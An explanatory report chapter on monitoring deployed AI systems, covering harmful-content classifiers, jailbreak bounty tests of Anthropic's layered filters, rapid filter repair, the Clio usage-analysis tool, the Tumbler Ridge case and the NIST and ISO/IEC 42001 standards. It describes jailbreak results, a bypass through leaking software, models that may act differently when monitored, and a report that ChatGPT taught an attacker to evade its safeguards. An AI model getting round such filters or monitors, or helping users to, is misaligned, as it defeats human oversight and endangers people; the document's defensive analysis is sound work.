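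Harm is also rare and takes many forms. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in only 0.04 per cent of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, and hateful threats in 0.017 per cent. An employee who read 1,000 random prompts a day would see self-harm two or three times a week. If such prompts became twice as common, a control chart of that sample would take about three weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the employee would need a separate chart for every other kind of harm. Drift tests don't solve this problem, because they also detect changes in the topics people bring to a chatbot, such as during exam seasons and elections, and most of those changes are harmless.

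### Releasing in stages

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, through an interface it controlled. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) presents the way it managed this access as a safety method. The company assessed a model's risks before release, then admitted a small group of users, capped how much text each could generate, tried out new uses with a few customers, and reviewed incidents. It dropped its waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

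The argument for this method is that nobody can list every misuse in advance, so it is better for problems to appear while few people have access and each can do little damage. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it then stopped hundreds of actors misusing its GPT-3 model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

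OpenAI had limited the length of generated texts because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. When it ran a pilot with longer texts, it found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI said its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it published no figures, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it earns money from releasing models. Small trials, like testing before release, also tend to miss rare problems.

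A more serious objection is that learning from use means something has to go wrong first. A shop can repay a customer whom its chatbot misled, but nobody can take back working instructions for a biological weapon. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) favour quick repairs after release, but concede in *Rapid Response* that these alone may be inadequate where a single output can cause great harm. Staged release also assumes that the developer can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, cannot do this because anyone can keep a copy.

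OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* replies to part of this objection. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If it improves in sudden jumps, they should treat current systems with far more caution than their apparent power suggests, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2.

Developers can also put strong preventive controls in place before release against irreversible harms, and learn about other harms from use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took this approach when they could not rule out that their new models might help someone create a biological weapon, adding stricter security and real-time monitoring. This approach is reasonable as long as the developer recognises the irreversible harms beforehand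 and the extra controls work. In its 2022 account, OpenAI claimed only that some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

### How OpenAI trained its filter on real traffic

In 2022, OpenAI was using text from its early customers to improve a classifier for harmful content. Markov and colleagues divided this content into sexual material, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for the most severe cases. They then repeatedly sampled text, labelled it, retrained the classifier and tested it.

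The team took a large random batch of real traffic, masked personal details and scored every text with the current classifier. It sent only a small part of the batch to human annotators. It chose some of these texts at random so that the sample still reflected ordinary use. It chose others for their high scores, which made them likely examples of rare harms. The rest had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and human labels would improve it most.

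The labels also needed checking, because about 97 per cent of randomly chosen texts were harmless and an annotator who marked everything as harmless would have been right almost every time. For each category, auditors therefore checked ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier considered more likely harmful than not. The team also split its training data in half, trained a separate model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Texts where the model disagreed with the human label went on a list of suspected errors. If auditors found that more than 30 per cent of a sample from this list was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole list.

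Before releasing a new version of the classifier, employees tried to make it fail. An early version had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, apparently because those words often appear alongside abuse. The team used templates to write 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. On real traffic, the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where a score of 1 means finding every hateful text without a false alarm.

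Real examples helped more than artificial ones. When the team added 60,000 labelled texts from its own traffic, the score for hate rose again, to 0.843, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.086 to 0.621. How the team chose those examples also mattered. In each of three experimental rounds, it scored 500,000 texts and sent about 2,000 to annotators. About 40 per cent of the texts chosen with its selection method were harmful, compared with 3.4 per cent of those picked at random. The method also found 22 times as many hateful threats as random selection.

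The weakness of this cycle is that the existing classifier largely determines which texts people review. If it confidently rates a new kind of harm as harmless, annotators see examples only through the random part of the sample, which seldom includes rare harms. The training data also had little text in languages other than English, only about 5 per cent, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages.

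### Ten harmful conversations in a million

False alarms were a problem for the shoe shop, and they get much worse when harm is rarer. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful conversations and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It will find nine or ten of the harmful conversations and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 500 is real. The shoe shop's classifier had lower recall and a higher false-positive rate, yet one in five of its alerts was real, because false promises were 500 times more common than harmful conversations are in this example.

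If each alert takes three minutes to review, the day's alerts require 250 hours of work, or more than 30 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer sees a real case about once every three working days, and could close every alert unread and be right 99.8 per cent of the time. People in this position tend to give every alert less attention, including the real ones, which is known as alert fatigue. If reviewers miss three in ten of the real cases that reach them, the organisation finds only about two thirds of the harmful conversations, even though its monitor still has a recall of 95 per cent.

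The organisation could add a second classifier that checks only the flagged conversations. Suppose this classifier flags 90 per cent of the harmful conversations it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Alerts for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Flagged by one classifier | 9.5 | about 5,000 | about 530 |
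| Flagged by both classifiers | 8.6 | about 50 | about 7 |

One person can now review the day's alerts in three hours, and one in seven is real, a slightly higher share than with the old Epic sepsis alerts at Michigan. The tradeoff is that the organisation misses about one more harmful conversation a day. If the second classifier had screened all the traffic alone, its false-positive rate of 1 per cent would have meant 10,000 false alarms. Because it processes only one conversation in 200, it is acceptable for it to be slow and expensive.

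The calculation assumes that the second classifier wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it receives. That is optimistic, because the first classifier passes on the harmless conversations that most resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene. If the second classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of them, 1,000 false alarms remain. An operator should therefore test the second classifier on conversations the first has flagged, and choose two classifiers that tend to make different mistakes.

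### Layered filters and what they cost

A filter that blocks answers automatically needs no reviewers, but its false alarms block legitimate requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on this trade-off. Its filters defend against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives an answer it should refuse. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in a subject such as chemical weapons. Someone without expertise could use one to get help at every step of a long process.

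In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of rules in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and other programs translated and reworded them. The researchers trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier estimates after every few letters whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples instead of waiting for them to come from users.

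To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak at first seemed successful because the surrounding software kept sending a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer, a fault that testing the classifier alone would have missed.

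The early version refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. It blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38 per cent of real traffic and needed 23.7 per cent more computing. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the early version, so they provide little evidence about the practical one. Anthropic later reported that a participant in a public test had found one universal jailbreak.

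Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced the replacement in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that the older filters could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own but was harmful as a reply to a particular question. They replaced the two filters with one that judges the answer together with the question, which made the system stronger but 50 per cent more expensive to run. To reduce this cost, they used two stages, as in the calculation above.

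The first stage is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers that it normally discards. The probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then averages the two scores, because the researchers found that a probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do.

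Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a bypass as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
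| Small filter, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1 per cent, and says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of traffic. However, when the researchers rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall may have come from better training and tuning rather than from the two stages. The final system still refuses 500 requests in every million, and nearly all of those are probably harmless.

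The evidence that the final design is stronger is thinner than it looks in the table. If the final design were no better than the old one, testers would have found three or four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about one time in nine by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours. Nobody in the reward programme had found one for the previous two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

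### Updating a filter from a single example

No filter stops every attack, so operators also need to fix filters quickly when they fail. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that skilled attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. Peng and colleagues asked how many successful attacks a developer needs to see before it can block similar ones.

The researchers used six known types of attack on three language models, each protected by a filter that checks requests. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each type, or only one in the hardest case. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each type, in the same style but with different forbidden requests. They retrained the filter on these imitations and harmless requests, then tested it on new attacks of the same types and on versions that an attacker might devise to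 get around the update.

With one example of each type, the best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the filter on the single examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3 per cent when they used all the imitations. A simpler method that searched requests for telltale text worked well against repeats of an attack but much less well against altered versions, a weakness that a filter on the word "refund" would also have had in the shoe shop.

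These results measure how many examples a repair needs, but a real operator also has to consider how long the repair takes. Someone must notice the attack, confirm it, update the filter, check that legitimate requests still get through, and release the change. The method suits harms that require using a bypass for a long time, because the operator may close it before the attacker has finished. Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could recognise a successful attack afterwards, so the method does not help with attacks that nobody notices. They also warn that attackers who know how the updates work may design attacks to exploit them.

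### Finding misuse that nobody thought to look for

A filter can find only the harms its developers have specified. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built for Anthropic that groups conversations by subject without a list of harms, so analysts can notice patterns they did not expect.

The tool first uses a language model to summarise one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the summaries with similar numbers. Another language model writes a title and a short description for each group, and the tool sorts the groups into broader topics. An analyst can browse these topics on a map and colour the map by, for example, how often the safety filters flagged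 each group.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio identified the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than paying people to read them.

Clio revealed one network of accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. The pattern appeared only when Clio grouped conversations from many accounts. Staff then investigated and removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it did not expect to foresee every way people might misuse that version.

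The tool can also check existing filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the ratings for each group of conversations with how often the filters had flagged it. The filters wrongly flagged job applications, questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexual content, and flagged only 31 per cent of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations. This is a more efficient way for an operator to estimate recall than reading unflagged conversations at random. But the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the filters both make.

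Clio's privacy protections limit what analysts can see. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. If the minimum is 50 conversations, analysts won't see a new form of misuse that appears in only 49. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off both protections and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts, which gives analysts more detail but reduces users' privacy. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

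The protections in ordinary use are also weaker than they once seemed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. The simulated attacker was an outsider who knew a little about his target and could add conversations and read the published descriptions. He could recover the target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases.

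Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers study data on how people use Claude. An independent audit for the pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that wider access gives more people a reason to try this. They want a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues had considered hard to apply to written descriptions. Such a guarantee would limit how much any one conversation could change the published result, so it would probably hide more of the small patterns analysts look for.

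### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

Monitoring can identify a dangerous user and still fail to prevent harm. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account and banned it in June 2025, but had not told the police. According to Michael Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the company had concluded that the activity did not meet its standard for telling them, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

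The ban was the only measure used to contain the attacker. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the attacker created a second account after losing the first, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after the shooting. A ban may work against a spammer who has to keep paying for new accounts, but it does little about a person who may be planning violence. It can also leave the company unable to see what that person does next, unless staff can link a new account to the old one.

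After the Canadian government summoned its executives to Ottawa, OpenAI wrote to the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that it had changed its rules for referring violent cases to the police "over the past several months". According to The Logic, which quotes the letter, OpenAI said it would refer the account banned in June 2025 under the new rules. Global News asked exactly when the changes had taken effect but had received no answer by the time it published its report. The date matters because, if the new rules were already in force before February, a review of old bans might have brought the case to the police in time.

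In March, OpenAI also promised to strengthen its criteria for referrals and take more account of the country and community involved. Solomon said that the company would also apply the new standard to cases it had flagged in the past and report any that qualified to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this. Reviewing past cases would be sensible because a better rule for new alerts does not address people whom the old rule missed. The shoe shop had to look for customers its chatbot had already misled for the same reason.

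It is harder to say how low the threshold for reporting users should be. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of the users go on to attack someone. If it reports every account, the police receive 2,000 reports for each future attacker. Police officers can suffer from alert fatigue just as a company's reviewers can. They may also question novelists, or people who turned to a chatbot because they were afraid of their own thoughts. Geist argues for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reports to the police.

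On the other hand, people may die if a case is missed, and the police may know things about a person that would make a weak warning much stronger. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is particularly doubtful. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a rule that requires immediate danger could exclude a person whose plans develop slowly. Dropping that requirement but still requiring credible evidence would add fewer false reports than referring everyone. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would keep studying how to assess whether a risk is imminent and credible.

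British Columbia is now suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If that is correct, the preventive controls failed as well as the escalation. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, The Canadian Press reported in October 2026.

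## Management standards for AI monitoring, from 2023

An AI company has to settle who decides whether to report a violent conversation to the police, who may change the rule for that decision, and who reviews old cases when the rule changes. Two voluntary documents published in 2023 set out how an organisation could assign duties of this kind before it needs them. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

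### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policy and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system, and under Manage, it acts on the results. Each function contains numbered outcomes to achieve. NIST says these are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them.

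The Measure outcomes apply to the controls and the monitor as well as to the AI system. An organisation should monitor the system and its components in real use (Measure 2.4), regularly assess whether its existing controls work (1.2), and evaluate its measurement methods (2.13). The shoe shop would have to know how often its chatbot drafts a false promise, how many of these the reply-checking program blocks, and how many of the rest the classifier finds. If it tracked only the classifier's alerts, it could mistake a lack of alerts from a broken classifier for a sign that the chatbot was behaving well.

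NIST also recommends involving assessors who did not build the system, though they may work for the same company. Users should have a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. The organisation should write down any risk that it cannot or will not measure, because a manager who sees no figure for a risk could otherwise assume there is no problem.

Under Manage, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan that covers user reports, appeals, incident response, recovery and changes to the system. It also has a procedure for unforeseen risks and makes someone responsible for switching off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. At the shoe shop, somebody sent all refund questions to staff at half past four on a Wednesday. The shop might have acted sooner if an employee had already known the decision was theirs.

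NIST's companion Playbook suggests practical steps and records for each outcome. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary of part of the Playbook by the US privacy group EPIC, lists records such as decisions on how much risk to tolerate, the risks that remain after treatment, and plans for continuous monitoring. The framework sets no minimum recall or maximum time to detection, because NIST leaves such limits to each organisation. NIST is now revising the framework.

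### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's "management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes it uses to pursue its objectives. India has adopted the standard unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Much of it overlaps with NIST's framework. NIST matches its outcome on monitoring in real use to clause 9.1 of the standard and the annex controls on monitoring and logging, and its outcome on unforeseen risks to clause 10.2.

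The numbered clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 set out what an organisation "shall" do, and a company must meet all of them to be certified. Annex A adds 38 reference controls. A company may leave some out, but it must justify each omission in a document called the statement of applicability. Annex B gives advice on carrying out the controls, and a company may ignore this advice without giving reasons.

Clause 9 first requires the company to decide what to monitor and measure, by what methods and when, and to keep evidence of the results. The company must also hold internal audits at planned intervals to check whether it follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the management system is "effectively implemented and maintained". The auditors must be impartial, and they report to the relevant managers. Top management then reviews trends in failures and corrections, the monitoring and audit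 results, and the status of actions from earlier reviews. A repair that a department keeps postponing should therefore come up at every review.

Clause 8 contains the most direct requirement on controls. A company must monitor how effective they are, and consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results. It must also reassess its risks at planned intervals and whenever it makes a significant change. Reassessment would have helped the shoe shop only if someone had recognised that the shorter return period affected the chatbot, but the legal department saw it as a change to the terms of sale.

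Several annex controls cover operation and monitoring. A company that adopts them monitors performance, makes repairs and updates, provides support, and keeps event logs at least while the system is in use. It gives outsiders a way to report harm and prepares a plan for telling users about incidents. Employees need a channel for raising concerns, and Annex B recommends anonymity or confidentiality and protection from reprisals. Annex B also suggests a written plan for failures, which might include rolling back the system, switching off some features and notifying customers.

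For each measure of performance, Annex B advises the company to choose acceptable values, drawing on expert advice and on how well the work was done without AI. Its example is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The shoe shop's classifier had a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent, which gives an F1 score of 0.32. A classifier with the two figures reversed would have the same score but would miss four in five false promises instead of one in four. If a missed event does much more harm than a false alarm, a company should set a separate minimum for recall.

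### One failed control under clause 10

Clause 10 requires continual improvement and a set response to each "nonconformity", which is a failure to meet a requirement. The requirement may come from the law, the standard or the company's own plans. A nonconformity doesn't have to harm anyone, so the clause covers many near misses that legal definitions of an incident leave out. However, a new kind of harm may not count as a nonconformity if it involves no breach of an existing requirement.

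Suppose the shoe shop adopts the standard and writes in its monitoring plan that the classifier will examine at least 95 per cent of conversations. The manager who chose that figure did not know that the classifier skips conversations that aren't in English. Two months later, an internal auditor compares the chatbot's logs with the classifier's records and finds that the classifier has examined only 80 per cent of conversations. The shop has a nonconformity even though no customer has complained.

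The shop must first correct the failure and deal with its consequences. Employees read 2,000 skipped conversations, find ten false promises and contact the ten customers. The shop then looks for the cause and finds that it had bought the classifier when the chatbot worked only in English, and that the marketing department later added French and German without telling the monitoring team. Clause 10 also requires a search for similar failures, and the shop finds that its filter for abusive messages skips the same conversations.

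The shop's corrective action is to have a program translate each conversation into English before it reaches the classifier. Coverage rises to 100 per cent, but the shop must still review whether the action was effective. It had decided beforehand that recall in the new languages must be at least 70 per cent. To test this, an employee writes 400 conversations in French and German that contain false promises and mixes them into the traffic. Annex B mentions this technique of deliberately introducing errors to test performance. The classifier flags 248 of the 400, or 62 per cent.

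The translation program had been confusing refunds with exchanges. After correcting it, the shop repeats the test with 400 new conversations, and the classifier flags 300, or 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence range is about 71 to 79 per cent, all above the minimum. The shop then changes its procedures so that nobody can add a language without approval from the monitor's owner.

An auditor from a certification body could follow the case through these documents:

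| Document | What the auditor can check in it |
|---|---|
| Statement of applicability | Whether the shop adopted the controls on monitoring and logging, and its reasons for any it left out |
| Monitoring plan | The 95 per cent target, the method and the person responsible |
| Event logs | How many conversations took place and how many the classifier examined |
| Internal audit report | Who found the gap, when, and which managers heard about it |
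| Record of the nonconformity | The ten customers, the cause, and the similar fault in the abuse filter |
| Results of the corrective action | Both tests, including the one that failed |
| Minutes of the management review | Whether leaders discussed the failure and approved the new procedure |

Clause 10 requires records of the failure, the actions taken and the results, but it does not specify how to test a corrective action, how many cases to use or how long to wait. The shop could have produced a document for every row of the table even if it had only asked an engineer whether the translation program was running and recorded the answer "yes". A strict auditor might object that this did not review whether the corrective action worked, but could not cite a test that the standard prescribes.

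### What practitioners say is missing

The standards leave the choice of method to companies, so they are only as useful as the methods available. For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which found best practices still scattered, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners what obstacles they faced. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies and two with experts from outside government (26 invited from universities, civil society and industry, and 157 from NIST's AI Consortium). They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from those papers' references and participants' suggestions.

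Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring. Each has obstacles of its own.

| Category | What it measures | Examples of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers to compare with, and no established baselines or thresholds |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
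| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of what users intend, and surveys that most users ignore |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, rules and guidelines | Changing rules, and organisations that do not track breaches of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | No settled measures, and harms too spread out to appear in single incident reports |

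Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Practitioners may be struggling with problems that researchers have neglected. But the counts depend on what participants happened to raise and how two people classified it, so they are weak evidence of how serious each problem is.

Rao and colleagues also describe five groups of obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring. The first is a lack of trusted methods and tools. The second is poor visibility, since a company that builds on someone else's model often cannot inspect it, and the developer may not know how its customers use it. The third is the pace of change, because suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. The fourth is incentives, as customers may not pay for monitoring and companies have reasons to keep their failures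 private. The fifth is cost, including the difficulty of hiring qualified people.

One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know which measurements to take, what to do after detecting an anomaly, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Morales and colleagues, whose paper was among the 87, warn that performance figures can be misleading without standard metrics.

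Monitoring is hard to standardize partly because good monitoring depends on how a system is used. A shop can check a chatbot's refund promise against its terms, but a company offering a chatbot for companionship has no such document. Privacy also limits what an operator can record, and models can give different answers to the same request. Any universal guideline would therefore be either vague or wrong for many systems. Rao and colleagues also suggest that useful methods may exist in research outside AI under other names. Shewhart's control charts and the mining industry's checks on critical controls are plausible examples.

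The workshops took place more than a year after ISO and IEC published their management standard, so the standard had not met the need. However, the participants were not a representative sample, and some may have been unaware of existing guidance. The literature review did not cover anything published after June 2025. Still, several of the papers described the same lack of standards and practical instructions.

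### What developers have published

Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers for eight practices. They classed each practice as explicit, ambiguous or not mentioned, where "ambiguous" includes a general commitment with no operational detail. Their results, counted by practice, are as follows.

| Practice | Explicit | Ambiguous | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
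| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting security flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tracing outputs or monitoring use downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

All 11 developers mention monitoring outputs, but almost half do not explain how. OpenAI, for example, refers to a monitoring and incident response plan without giving operational details. Amazon and Microsoft each describe six of the eight practices explicitly, while Meta describes none, since its framework deals mainly with assessing risks before release. Five frameworks do not mention reporting channels and five do not mention escalation routes, although ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for each. Cohere, Google DeepMind and Meta mention neither.

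Sidhu and colleagues warn that these frameworks do not show everything a company does internally. According to the survey, Anthropic's framework does not mention monitoring users, yet the company's staff used Clio to find a network of accounts, which they investigated and removed. A company can also describe a practice and still carry it out badly. OpenAI has explicit entries for user monitoring and escalation, but it did not tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

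Some of the classifications are also debatable. The survey lists the developer Magic as having an explicit reward programme, but its summary of Magic's policies mentions only a web form for reporting vulnerabilities. The counts are therefore better evidence of what developers have publicly committed to than of how well they monitor their systems.

### Whether a certificate shows that controls work

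Critics say a certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, not that the process prevents harm. A blog post by the vendor Aguardic describes certification as evidence that, within a defined scope, a governance structure exists and has people assigned to it. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but the standard's wording supports much of the criticism.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company decides which parts of its business the management system covers and sets many of its own requirements. The standard defines effectiveness as how far a company carries out the activities and achieves the results it planned. If the shoe shop had planned for its monitor to catch 30 per cent of false promises and it caught 35 per cent, the monitor would be effective in this sense, even though it missed about two in three.

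ISO/IEC 42001 also counts policies as controls and notes that a control may not have its intended effect. The shoe shop's "responsible AI policy" does not count as a control under ICMM's stricter test for mines, but documenting such a policy is one of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001's annex.

Defenders can reply that certification involves more than reading policies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then how effectively it operates. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Clauses 8 and 10 also require companies to check that controls and corrective actions work.

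A formal structure is also valuable in itself. The shoe shop's chatbot originally failed partly because nobody was responsible for its documents, and an auditor would have discovered this by asking for the owner's name. Customers can also require certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* reports that companies with high-risk AI uses in a Microsoft supplier programme must obtain it, although the standard is otherwise voluntary.

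The Epic sepsis model shows how a careful process can still produce the wrong answer. A hospital that checked the model on schedule against Epic's own definition of sepsis could have shown an auditor a complete set of good results, and the auditor might not have known enough medicine to question the definition.

Evidence from mining supports both sides. In most of the fatal incidents that ICMM assessed in 2025, the company already had the right control but carried it out poorly. Critics can take this as proof that a documented control may protect nobody, while defenders can answer that regular audits and assigned owners are meant to detect poor execution. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare failures at certified and uncertified companies, and account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. None of the arguments above uses such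 a comparison.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of problem in managing the risks of advanced AI. Some persist because organisations do not apply accepted methods, and others because experts have not agreed on a method. An auditor can do a lot about a company that has not tested its refund filter, but if nobody knows a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when monitored, the auditor can only confirm that the company has recorded the risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses narrow AI systems, so its certificates are probably less informative about general-purpose models and agents.

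As critics point out, a certificate alone does not show that a control works. But the standard does require evidence of effectiveness, as its defenders note, and an auditor who insists on seeing that evidence can learn a great deal. A company's certificate is stronger evidence that its controls work if the company set a measurable target for each important control and someone tested the control against it.

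### Indicators with set thresholds

Companies can build such targets into their routine with two kinds of indicator. A risk indicator, such as the number of false promises a chatbot makes each week, measures how much danger there is. A control indicator, such as the share of those promises that the monitor catches, measures how well a safeguard is working. For each indicator, the company decides in advance on a threshold and what will happen if the figure crosses it. The mine that must act when 5 per cent of inspections find unrepaired ventilation faults is using a control indicator.

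Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies monitoring AI systems set a target for the average time to detection and limits for false alarms and missed events. If detection took longer than the target, a fixed rule would require a response such as an external audit. Companies would review their alert thresholds every month or quarter, and after any major change to the model or its filters. Rules that suppress repetitive alerts would never be allowed to hide the most severe ones. The proposals draw largely on existing standards and research, and Sidhu and colleagues did not test whether companies that follow them have fewer incidents.

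The two kinds of indicator work best together, because a more dangerous situation requires a stronger control. Suppose the shoe shop will tolerate no more than ten undetected false promises a week. The share it needs to catch is then

required share = 1 − 10 / (false promises made each week).

The monitor needs to catch half of the chatbot's false promises if there are 20 a week, 80 per cent if there are 50, and 90 per cent if there are 100. Since its repair, the shop's monitor has examined every conversation and caught 75 per cent of false promises, which is enough for up to 40 a week. The shop can therefore set its threshold at 40. Above that, refund questions go to staff until the monitor improves or the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

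The shop cannot count false promises directly, because it sees only those that the monitor catches. If confirmed cases fall from 30 a week to 15, the shop cannot tell from that count alone whether the chatbot has improved or the monitor has got worse. It can find out by checking how many of the planted test conversations the monitor catches. If the monitor still catches 75 per cent of them, the true number of false promises has fallen from about 40 a week to 20. If it now catches half as many as before, the chatbot is still making about 40 false promises a week, and 25 of them go undetected.

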